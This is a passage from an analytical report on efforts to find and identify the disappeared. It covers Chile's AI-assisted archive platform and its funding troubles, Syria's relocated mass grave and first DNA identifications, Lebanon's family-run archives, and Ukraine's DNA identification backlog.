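Unholster planned saved searches that notify an investigator when a newly added document matches. That would suit archives that arrive a few boxes at a time over many years. Under the design, users could also correct misread words by hand, and the system would keep a record of the corrections.

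The company had studied Angelus and praised its ontology, the fixed set of categories and relations that keeps the data consistent, but criticised the amount of manual tagging and the lack of a record of users' actions. The Chilean design fixes both problems. However, its graph may contain a line before anyone has read the page behind it, whereas in Angelus someone has read the sentence behind each line. This makes the analyst's check much more important in the Chilean platform.

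By the time of the ministry's note, Unholster had delivered the document processing, the text search, the repository of names and places, the digital archive and the data from the old system. It had not yet delivered the parts that most resembled Boric's promise: the language model for events, the graphs, the map and the module for investigators' hypotheses.

### The contract with Unholster

The company won the design contract in a tender, but the ministry then hired it directly, without a new tender, to build the platform. CIPER put the price at 619 million pesos, roughly 650,000 US dollars at the time. On 12 August 2024, three days after CIPER's report, AFDD (2024), the main association of relatives of the disappeared, demanded an end to the contract and sanctions for those responsible at the ministry.

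AFDD objected to anyone making a business of the search for its members' relatives and to what it called an attempt to "privatise the archives". It said the ministry had undervalued offers from universities and international bodies. It also complained that nobody had told the families about the contract, which dated from January. The monitoring committee had met three times that year, and officials had not mentioned the contract at any of those meetings.

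The ministry gives its side in a note. It says the agreement with the IMFD could not produce results fast enough, and that the institute did not bid when the design went out to tender. Officials then asked the institute to advise on the platform, but it would not advise a private company for free, and the two sides could not agree on payment. In January 2024 the ministry and the institute's new director discussed having the institute analyse the data once Unholster had processed it. The company had also met the then justice minister, Luis Cordero, in early 2023. Officials say in the note that they did not register the meeting as lobbying because the company was presenting its work on an earlier truth commission's report and was not trying to sell a product.

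This is a reasonable case for using a company, since the university project had stalled for lack of staff and machines, but a weaker one for awarding the contract directly. Several firms had competed for the design, so the ministry could probably have held a competition for the larger job too. The note does not explain why it didn't, though speed may have been the reason. The families' complaint about secrecy is stronger than the objection to the direct contract, because telling the committee would have had no drawback.

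Whether the fear of privatised archives is justified depends on details hardly discussed in the dispute. Unholster proposed open-source operating systems, libraries and databases, which would make it easier for the state to change supplier, though some OCR and monitoring services would be paid subscriptions. The main safeguard would be a contract under which the state owns the scans, the extracted data and the code, and can run the system without the company.

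Cooperation continued despite the quarrel. By December 2025 Gaby Rivera of AFDD was chairing the monitoring committee, whose members described their work with the authorities as critical and constructive.

### What two years of work produced

The ministry's report of December 2025 classes twelve of the plan's 23 actions as complete and eleven as under way. "Complete" often means that a procedure exists. Fieldwork, for example, counts as complete even though it continues. The numbers for the search itself are more informative:

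| Work | Result | Scale or next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | A pilot covering 66 victims, due to end in February 2026 | 1,469 victims on the list |
| Closed court cases | 4 requests to reopen | 71 cases in the first stage of review |
| Field operations, November 2023 to October 2025 | 157 | 114 ordered by courts |
| Samples by September 2025 | 43 from relatives, 87 from bones | Comparison in the genetic bank |
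| Bones sent for radiocarbon dating | 412 | 30 samples sent on to foreign laboratories |

Fieldwork grew fastest, from 44 operations in 2024 to 107 in the first ten months of 2025. Teams went to mine shafts, deserts, riverbanks and cemeteries, and to Colonia Dignidad, a German settlement where the secret police tortured and killed prisoners. According to the report's conclusions, relatives took part in every operation, but its figures show them at 74 of 157, or 47%.

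It is unclear what the operations found. Neither the chapter on forensic identification nor the conclusions gives the number of victims located or identified since 2023. The committee writes that very few remains have been found so far. One new case, in La Serena, ended when experts established that the bones were not human. That result is useful, but in a count of operations it is treated the same as the discovery of a grave.

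The report also credits no discovery or identification to AI in its chapters on trajectories, fieldwork and forensic work. The software may still have helped someone find a document that led to a dig. Finding out would require the plan to record whether each lead came from a search on the platform, a witness, a judge's own file or a family. Fieldwork increased while the platform was being built, but by then judges and officials were also meeting regularly and the plan was paying for digs, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the software helped.

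The pilot suggests that most of the time goes into deciding whether documents are true and how they fit together. The committee approved the method for reconstructing trajectories only in September 2025, almost two years after work began, and the ministry expected to finish the first 66 in February. If that is about five months' work, the same pace would mean roughly six years for the 961 victims whose cases already have a final judgment, and over nine years for the whole list. These are probably overestimates, because teams usually speed up after a pilot, but they are still far longer than the ten days of computing in Unholster's estimate. The ministry was also still hiring people to fill the database.

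The review of closed cases was also slow. Lawyers found closed investigations concerning 300 of the disappeared and chose 71 cases, involving 92 victims, for the first stage. They gave priority to cases that ordinary or military courts had closed without the involvement of the specially appointed judges who now handle these crimes. After about two years, they had asked courts to reopen four cases. Some of the others may offer no grounds for reopening, so they are not necessarily failures of the review.

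Meanwhile the SML, the forensic service that misidentified remains from Patio 29, was trying to clear its storerooms. Many old bones come from archaeological sites or ordinary cemeteries, and radiocarbon dating can rule these out before anyone pays for DNA tests.

Normal radiocarbon dating measures how much carbon-14 has decayed since death. With a half-life of 5,730 years, the loss over 50 years is only

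1 − 2<sup>−50/5,730</sup> ≈ 0.6%

which is too little to date a victim of the dictatorship. But nuclear weapons tests sharply increased the carbon-14 in the air during the 1950s and early 1960s, and the level has fallen since. People absorbed it through their food. Bones with clearly raised carbon-14 belong to somebody who was alive after the tests began, while bones without it are probably older. Because bone renews itself slowly, the result is a range of years, and it can't separate a prisoner killed in 1974 from a man who died in an accident that winter.

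The SML sent 212 samples for dating between July 2024 and July 2025, and another 200 from boxes held at the University of Chile. It sent 30 samples from cases whose dates fitted the dictatorship to foreign laboratories and was waiting for the results. The service also took over genetic databases that outside experts had managed, and gained wider accreditation for its genetics laboratory in June 2025. These steps may lead to more identifications than the document platform, though no total had yet been published for either.

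### What stayed outside the software

The platform can search only the papers that institutions have found, released and scanned. The ministry and its partners produced a first national catalogue of relevant archives in 2024, and in May 2025 they brought in the two national police forces. At the end of 2025 the defence ministry's papers had still not been digitised, and the plan still needed new agreements to guarantee access to other collections. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an institution is withholding missing papers or officers burnt them.

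Soldiers who secretly moved bodies had good reason not to record where they took them. Investigators found the ravine near Lake Rapel only after a colonel confessed, and no program could have extracted that location from a file that did not mention it. Software can help a judge ask a suspect better questions, for instance by showing that his unit was nearby on the night in question, but the suspect can still refuse to answer.

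Specially appointed judges investigate the dictatorship's crimes, order excavations and instruct the SML. They ordered 73% of the field operations, and the plan's own staff carried out the other 43 outside court proceedings. Court control is slower than letting analysts dig wherever the graph looks promising, but it preserves evidence for a trial and lets someone outside the project reject a weak lead. Judges and the plan's staff also had to settle how much of the court files the platform may use without exposing personal data.

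The official list may contain errors. In 2025 Chilean television reported that Bernarda Vera, a teacher listed as having disappeared in the south in October 1973, might be alive in Argentina. Such reports are painful for other families because the dictatorship claimed for years that the disappeared had simply gone abroad. A single survivor would be less than 0.1% of the list and would not support that claim. Software could be well suited to checking for such errors by comparing every name with later border, marriage and identity records and passing any match to a judge. The ministry's account of the list describes a procedure for adding omitted victims, but none for removing someone who is found to have survived.

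### The plan under President Kast

The December report ended by saying that the plan's fate now depended more on the country than on the will of any one government. José Antonio Kast became president in March 2026. On 31 March his justice minister, Fernando Rabat, dismissed three of the plan's operational leaders, Paulina Zamorano, Magdalena Garcés and Tamara Lagos, according to El Ciudadano's *«A Vengeance»*. Critics saw the dismissals as revenge. New governments in Chile often replace senior officials, so the dismissals alone don't prove that motive. But the plan lost people who knew its cases and its unfinished systems.

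The plan rests on a presidential decree, which a later government can change much more easily than a law. An older law makes finding the disappeared an inalienable right of their families and of Chilean society, and it obliges the state to search. But it does not set how many researchers the state must employ or require any particular program to continue. The government can therefore nearly halt the work by cutting its budget, without changing the decree or the law.

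Human rights organizations calculated in October that the 2027 budget bill, sent to Congress on 30 September, would cut the plan's funding by 27.71% and that of memorial sites by 36.74% (El Clarín de Chile, *Presupuesto 2027*, 2026). A group of 128 organizations accused the government of "budgetary asphyxiation" (El Ciudadano, *Agrupaciones de DDHH acusan "asfixia presupuestaria" del Gobierno*, 2026). Alicia Lira, who represents relatives of people the dictatorship executed and won the 2026 national human rights prize, sees an enormous difference between this government and Sebastián Piñera's earlier right-wing governments (El Mostrador, *Denuncian “asfixia presupuestaria” para 2027 en materia de derechos humanos*, 2026).

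The governing parties praised the bill as a move in the right direction because it restrained spending, according to Gómez's *Desde “los números no cuadran” a “cuida las cuentas fiscales”* (2026). CNN Chile's *Seguridad sube 7% y Culturas cae 10,1%* (2026) lists the whole justice ministry among those with the largest cuts, so at least part of the plan's loss may come from a general reduction. A supporter of the cuts could add that two years of work had produced few remains and no published count of identifications.

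Austerity does not fully explain the choice, however, because total public spending was due to rise by 1.5% and the budget for public security by 7%. If the organizations' figure is right, the plan would lose more than a quarter of its money. This contrast is fairly good evidence of a political decision to give the search a lower priority, but it does not establish that anyone wanted to protect the perpetrators.

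Congress then made the outlook worse. On 23 October El Mostrador's *Presupuesto 2027* (2026) reported that a joint subcommittee of both chambers had approved the justice budget but rejected the two provisions for the SML's forensic examinations and the plan's work. The subcommittee also cut a transfer for memorial sites to 1,000 pesos, about one US dollar. These decisions were not final, because the disputed items still had to go through the rest of the budget process.

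On 18 November, human rights groups were still warning that the rejection of the two provisions could leave the plan unable to operate, according to El Ciudadano's *Gobierno deja sin financiamiento el Plan Nacional de Búsqueda* (2026). The headline blames the government, although the subcommittee had voted the provisions down.

If the work were interrupted, the scans and the text already extracted from them would survive as long as someone kept the servers running, and a later government could resume the reading. Collecting blood from relatives is much more urgent. In its report, the ministry calls their advanced age a critical factor for identification, and some victims still have no family sample in the bank.

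## Syria, Lebanon and Ukraine: searches under way with current tools

When Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, after nearly 14 years of civil war, investigators gained access to Syria's prisons and burial grounds. Large-scale DNA matching, commercial satellite images and document-reading software already existed, so Syria could start using them almost at once, whereas Chile began reading its archives by machine fifty years after its coup. Syria is therefore a good place to see whether current tools make a whole search faster.

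### Syria's missing and the new commission

Nobody knows how many Syrians are missing. The Red Cross lists more than 38,000, probably only part of the total, according to Rudaw's *Over 38,000 remain missing in Syria*. In Al Jazeera's *Inside Syria’s fight to identify the disappeared* (2025), Mohammad Reda Jalkhi, head of the new National Commission for Missing Persons, cites documents of varying authenticity that put the number between 120,000 and 300,000. He expects the true number to be higher. Families report about 100 more missing people a day, according to Arab News' *Syria’s first DNA-based identifications offer hope for families of the missing* (2026), though some of these people are probably already on a list.

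The government created the commission on 17 May 2025, five months after Assad fell, whereas Guatemala took thirty years after its war to announce a comparable body. In November 2025 the commission agreed to work with ICMP, the Red Cross and a UN institution for Syria's missing, and it is compiling a national database from what families know, according to Syria Direct. In New Lines Magazine's *The White Helmets Search for Syria’s Disappeared*, the commission's spokeswoman, Zeina Shahla, says it is tough to tell families that an answer "might only be in 10 years".

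The security agencies left many documents behind. In the first days, people looking for prisoners scattered papers across the floors of prisons and intelligence offices and took some away, so part of the record is now out of order or missing.

Surviving evidence can tell a family whether missing relatives are dead even when no body has been found. Rania al-Abbasi, a dentist and chess champion, vanished with her husband and six children, aged 3 to 15, after government forces raided their home in Damascus in March 2013. Arab News' *Children of Syrian dentist disappeared under Assad likely dead* reports that in May 2026 the commission concluded "with a high degree of professional certainty" that all six children were dead. Relatives had recognised them in newly discovered material, and the search for their remains continues, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Last Traces of a Family the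 Assad Regime Marked for Destruction*. DNA cannot confirm the commission's conclusion until those remains are found. The family got this answer 13 years after the raid and about 17 months after the Assad regime fell, and the change of government probably did more to bring it about than any new technique.

### The grave that moved

During the war, activists reported a mass grave at Qutayfah, outside Damascus. In 2018 the presidential palace ordered the army to dig it up. Starting in February 2019, trucks carried bodies and soil to an emptied weapons depot in the desert near Dhumair, an hour's drive away, four nights a week for nearly two years. The officers called it Operation Move Earth. As at Srebrenica, the perpetrators moved the bodies after outsiders had learned where they were buried.

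Reuters journalists revealed the operation in October 2025. According to L'Orient Today's *Assad-era mass grave revealed, criminal investigation opens*, they spoke to 13 people with direct knowledge of it and analysed more than 500 satellite images. The images showed new trenches appearing at Dhumair as the graves at Qutayfah emptied. Online.UA's *Secret mass grave in the desert* reports that the new site has at least 34 trenches with a length of two kilometres.

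The United States owned the images of Srebrenica and decided who could use them. In Syria, reporters avoided that political obstacle by using images from commercial providers. Arab News' *Assad-era plot to hide thousands of Syria’s dead* reports that the operation stayed secret for six years. Even with the images, the reporters found the grave only after talking to drivers, soldiers, mechanics and diggers who had worked there.

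The reporters then looked for physical evidence they could gather without disturbing a crime scene. The James Hutton Institute's *How the Hutton’s Centre for Forensic Soil Science contributed to the identification* explains that satellite images were too coarse, and too sensitive to atmospheric conditions, for a close comparison of soil colours. The reporters therefore flew a drone over both sites and used software to join its photographs into two images ten times sharper than the satellite images.

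Forensic geologists read the soil colours on the Munsell scale, which describes each colour by its hue, lightness and intensity. The subsoil in recently dug pits at Qutayfah was 10R 5/2, a weak red. The soil at Dhumair was 10YR 6/1, a grey. The disturbed soil around the Dhumair trenches was redder and darker than the ground nearby, as expected if the trucks had brought subsoil from Qutayfah along with the bodies.

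This supports the witnesses but would be weak evidence without them, because digging also brings up Dhumair's own subsoil, which may differ in colour from its surface. Ahmed Ghazal, a mechanic who repaired the trucks, has pointed out a hole at Dhumair that never held bodies. He says the army meant to use it as a burial trench. It should expose the local subsoil, which would help to show whether digging alone could explain the colour. Lorna Dawson, the soil scientist who advised the reporters, told them that nothing could replace soil samples, but nobody has yet taken any. Only an exhumation can establish how many people lie there.

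Nobody guarded the site in the summer of 2025. Within weeks of the report, the new government set up a checkpoint, and police opened an investigation in November. Publicity protected this grave because the people who dug it were no longer in power.

The commission has scheduled exhumations at Dhumair and other mass graves of the Assad era for 2027, and is training staff and setting up laboratories in the meantime. Grand Bourg in Argentina provides a good argument for waiting, because gravediggers there quickly dug up hundreds of bodies that nobody could then identify. The work will be slow once it starts, because the bones are probably mixed, as at Srebrenica, and fragments may remain at Qutayfah, as they did at La Perla.

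### The first DNA identifications

By October 2026, DNA had helped identify remains in three Syrian cases, all that year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Syrian families of missing persons hopeful as DNA testing identifies remains*. The national commission completed two of the identifications, and Red Cross experts reviewed its findings before it told the families. The commission has not disclosed who the victims were or how they died.

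Much more is known about the third case. In August 2017 Manar Aliwi, her husband, their five children and her father were sheltering on the first floor of a building in Raqqa, where US-led aircraft were supporting an assault on Islamic State. The building collapsed in the early hours of 20 August. US airstrikes probably caused the collapse, according to *The First Genetic Identification of a Missing Person in Syria* (2026), a statement by SJAC, a human rights organization that worked on the case. Satellite images confirm that the building turned to rubble between 19 and 25 August. For years their relatives did not know whether the family had died there or fled and died somewhere else.

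A mine clearance organization found bones in the rubble in 2024, and a Syrian forensic team was searching the site that November. Identity papers led investigators to Aliwi's sister, who confirmed that the family had been hiding there. Clothes found with the remains matched those in a photograph from the same month. Two experts from FAFG, the Guatemalan forensic foundation, came to examine the skeletons and collect samples for its laboratory, while local staff took reference samples from relatives. FAFG identified Aliwi, her husband and all five children. The surviving relatives learned of the identifications in September 2026. The fate of Aliwi's father is still unclear.

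The search took about 109 months, of which 87 passed before the team was working in the rubble. If everything afterwards had taken no time, the search would have been 1.25 times faster (109/87). Better DNA methods could not have shortened the first seven years. Fighting and unexploded munitions explain some of that wait, but it is unclear how much of it was avoidable.

The case did not depend on Assad's fall either, since the team was already at the building a month earlier, in a city his government did not control. It was unusually favourable because the family had an address, there were few people in the building, and papers, clothes and close relatives had survived. For a prisoner buried at Qutayfah and moved to Dhumair, investigators may have only the relatives. SJAC fairly calls the case a test that proves identifications are currently possible in Syria, but it gives little indication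 of how quickly anyone could make thousands of them.

### What limits the pace in Syria

Syria's most obvious shortage is of laboratories. At the end of 2025, forensic staff in Damascus had a table of thigh bones from a single mass grave but were still waiting for a DNA laboratory. Commission staff attended DNA training in The Hague in September 2026, according to Jeles's *Syria joins specialized DNA program in The Hague to enhance capabilities* (2026). In its first ten years of DNA matching, ICMP identified about 1,700 people a year across the former Yugoslavia. At that rate, identifying 120,000 people would take about 70 years. Syria could work faster with several modern laboratories, but it would need to be much faster to finish while the parents of the missing are alive.

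The laboratories will also need blood from the right relatives. Between December 2024 and about October 2025, 817 relatives of 597 missing Syrians gave samples in Europe and Iraqi Kurdistan, according to ICMP (2025). That is about 1.4 relatives for each missing person, whereas identifying a victim in Bosnia usually took samples from three close relatives. The 597 are about 0.5% of Jalkhi's lower figure. Other organizations collect samples too, so the national share is higher, but most samples clearly have yet to be collected. Families can give blood before the graves are exhumed.

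North-east Syria already has a backlog of unidentified bodies. Teams there had exhumed over 6,000 since 2018, according to SJAC's *Forensic Trainers Visit Raqqa, Assess Potential for Missing Persons Identifications*. The seven members of the Aliwi household are equal to about 0.1% of that number. The trainers' visit was the first by foreign forensic experts in the five years since Islamic State lost its territory.

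It is also unclear who is in charge of a grave. At Dhumair, soldiers control the gate, the defence ministry issues permits, police have investigated, a district attorney has the file and the commission plans the exhumation. In August 2026 the interior minister and Jalkhi were still discussing a joint mechanism for investigating mass graves, according to Alalouni's *Syria's interior minister, missing persons chief discuss mass graves investigations* (2026). An earlier agreement would have required few resources, so some of this delay looks political, although a state rebuilding its institutions may just be slow.

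Syrians also disagree about whose victims the state should look for. Assad's security forces, Islamic State and other armed groups all made people disappear, and air strikes buried families like Aliwi's. The decree that set up a separate commission for transitional justice refers to the crimes of the former regime, and critics objected that it left out the victims of other perpetrators. The missing persons commission seems to take a broader view, since it is due to help return the Raqqa remains to the family.

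A narrow list would also make it harder to identify remains. A laboratory usually cannot tell who killed a person until it has identified the bones. If the database held DNA only from the families of Assad's prisoners, the bones of someone killed by Islamic State would match nobody, and the laboratory could not tell why.

### Lebanon: families' archives in place of a state search

More than 17,000 people vanished during Lebanon's 15-year civil war, which ended in 1990, according to Thomas's *Lebanon's Missing*. The official silence began during the war. After her husband, Adnan, was abducted in 1982, Wadad Halawani protested with other relatives, and the prime minister agreed to see a few of them if the rest went home. By her account, published by TIMEP (2026), he seemed moved but told them that "the eye sees, but the hand is powerless". She founded a committee of families, which was still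 campaigning decades later.

After Lebanon's civil war, parliament passed an amnesty that still shields perpetrators. In Argentina, a former officer who talks may go to prison, which gives him a reason to keep quiet. The amnesty removed much of that risk in Lebanon, but most perpetrators still kept quiet. It required nothing in return, so their silence does not prove that leniency never produces information. Militia leaders also went on to hold high office, so anyone who knew where a grave was still had reason to fear them.

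In November 2018 Lebanon's parliament passed Law 105, which recognises families' right to know what happened to their relatives and provides for an independent national commission to trace the missing and to find and exhume graves. The government appointed the first commissioners only in 2020, when the economy was collapsing. The 28 years between the end of the war and the law are among the clearest political delays in any of these countries, because passing a law, questioning militia leaders and fencing off a known burial site required no new technology.

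Meanwhile, families and private groups collected what information they could. One group, ACT, created Fushat Amal ("space for hope"), a website where people can add information, photographs and video about the missing. Rising Voices describes it as an attempt to bypass the government and gather answers from the public.

AI could connect accounts in such an archive that no one person has read together. A model could transcribe and translate old interviews, then find cases where two families in different towns described the same checkpoint on the same day. But 17,000 files make about 144 million pairs, so software that wrongly linked only one pair in a thousand would produce about 144,000 false leads. On an open website, ten entries that repeat one rumour can also look like ten witnesses, and a former militiaman can easily post a false account. Someone would have to check the promising links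 in person, and only an authority with legal powers could then open a grave.

Bouchebel's *The room she kept ready, and the promises of AI* (2026), published by the news site JusticeInfo in October 2026, concludes that AI is increasingly common in transitional justice but still seems to raise more questions than it provides effective results and support for victims. Experience in Chile and Mexico so far supports that conclusion. Chile's justice ministry credited no discovery or identification to its document platform after two years, and the developers of Mexico's tattoo search have not published how many families it has helped. The lack of reported results does not prove that these tools are useless, but anyone who asks Lebanese families to hand over their papers and recordings should be able to tell them what the last such project achieved.

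For some families, collecting DNA is a simpler and more urgent task. Militiamen took four of Imm Aziz's sons from southern Beirut in 1982. At 90 she still had their belongings, including shaving razors and brushes, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Archivists of Lebanon’s Amnesia*. A blood sample from her could link remains to the family, and a razor that only one son had used might show which of the four they belong to, if any of his DNA survives on it. Collecting both would take an afternoon, but the blood sample is possible only if she is still alive.

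### Ukraine: delays that remain when the government wants the names

Ukraine's dead are mainly war casualties, not victims of their own state, and the government wants to identify them. Any remaining delays are therefore unlikely to come from officials hiding a crime.

Ukraine's official register of the missing lists over 70,000 people, and more than 10,000 bodies were returned in 2025, according to Gwara Media's *Ukraine repatriated over 10,000 bodies of fallen soldiers, civilians over 2025*. By July 2026 forensic staff had registered more than 40,000 DNA samples from unidentified bodies and 170,000 from relatives. An official told the Associated Press that most of the 40,000 now have a match (ABC News, *Ukraine buries its unknown soldiers as families wait for identification*, 2026). That means over 20,000 matched samples in little more than four years, while ICMP has identified 15,716 people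 in Bosnia by DNA in almost 25. The two figures are not quite comparable, because one body may provide several samples, but Ukraine, a willing state with a central database, has evidently worked much faster.

Ukraine has also sped up the examination of returned bodies, replacing a morgue that managed one to three a day with an operation that handles about a hundred, according to Frontliner's *Names that wait*. At that pace, examining 6,000 bodies would take 60 working days, but when Russia handed over more than 6,000, interior minister Ihor Klymenko expected identification to take over a year. He said that some of the remains had been deliberately fragmented and mixed, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Urges Russian Families to Submit DNA to Identify Missing Soldiers*. Some bodies had also lain in the open for two years or were badly burnt.

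A new DNA laboratory helped to identify nearly 200 people in its first three months, according to *Current affairs* (2026), from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. Finland and six other countries pay into the fund that supported it. The laboratory belongs to a regional forensic centre that previously had to send some difficult samples elsewhere (Teige, *Bring Back Their Names*, 2026). If it keeps up its early pace, it will help to identify about 800 people a year, just over 1% of the number on the register. Another laboratory would eventually have identified some of these people, so the new one adds fewer than 800 identifications a year, but it also shortens the wait for those who would have been identified later.

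EU Neighbours East reports that mobile equipment supplied to the police gives a DNA test result in 94 minutes, instead of days to months. How much this helps a family depends on what other steps in the identification they are waiting for.

Ihor Yalynych, a soldier, died in the Kharkiv region in April 2022. His son Stanislav soon recognised him in a photograph of nine dead men on a Russian Telegram channel. Ukrainian forces retook the area that September, and the authorities recovered the body. According to Stanislav, the file then went to the police in Mykolaiv, who left it unprocessed for more than two years, and he could not give a DNA sample without it. The Mykolaiv police did not address his account of a lost file. He gave the sample in about January 2026, and the match took two months.

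Processing the file when it arrived would have roughly halved this four-year search, while an instant test would have shortened it by about 4%. No official seems to have gained anything from the delay, so it was not an attempt to hide the truth. The delay still counts as political in a weak sense by the standard used for the other countries, because the same laboratory could have found the match two years sooner if someone with authority over the file had acted on it.

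The other large gap is the lack of reference samples. In the first years of the invasion, soldiers did not have to give DNA when they joined. If a soldier left no sample, a close relative must provide one, but many relatives live under occupation or abroad, have lost touch with him or do not know that he is dead. Investigators sometimes search a missing man's flat for something that carries his DNA.

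The army has since begun to close this gap for serving soldiers. Nearly 600,000 had given DNA samples by November 2026, and the defence ministry is also preparing fingerprint and dental systems, according to UNN's *Почти 600 тысяч украинских военнослужащих сдали образцы ДНК для идентификации* (2026). If one of these soldiers dies, the laboratory will not need to find his relatives first. The interior ministry also has a pilot project that compares the fingerprints and faces of the dead with national databases, described in UNN's *Government launches experiment to identify deceased by biometric data*. Facial comparison will be of limited use for many of these bodies because of their condition.

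Some of the bodies that Russia sends to Ukraine are Russian. Ukraine and ICMP have therefore asked relatives of missing Russian soldiers to give DNA outside Russia, according to Barsukova's *Ukraine appeals for Russian DNA donations abroad to identify mistakenly transferred bodies* (2025). Investigators cannot be sure from a uniform which army a man belonged to, since Klymenko says that some Ukrainians held in Russian facilities may have died in Russian clothes. Ukraine keeps every unidentified body until it can confirm a name. Confirming a Russian soldier's name depends on his family being able to travel abroad and willing to give blood to a search run by their country's enemy.
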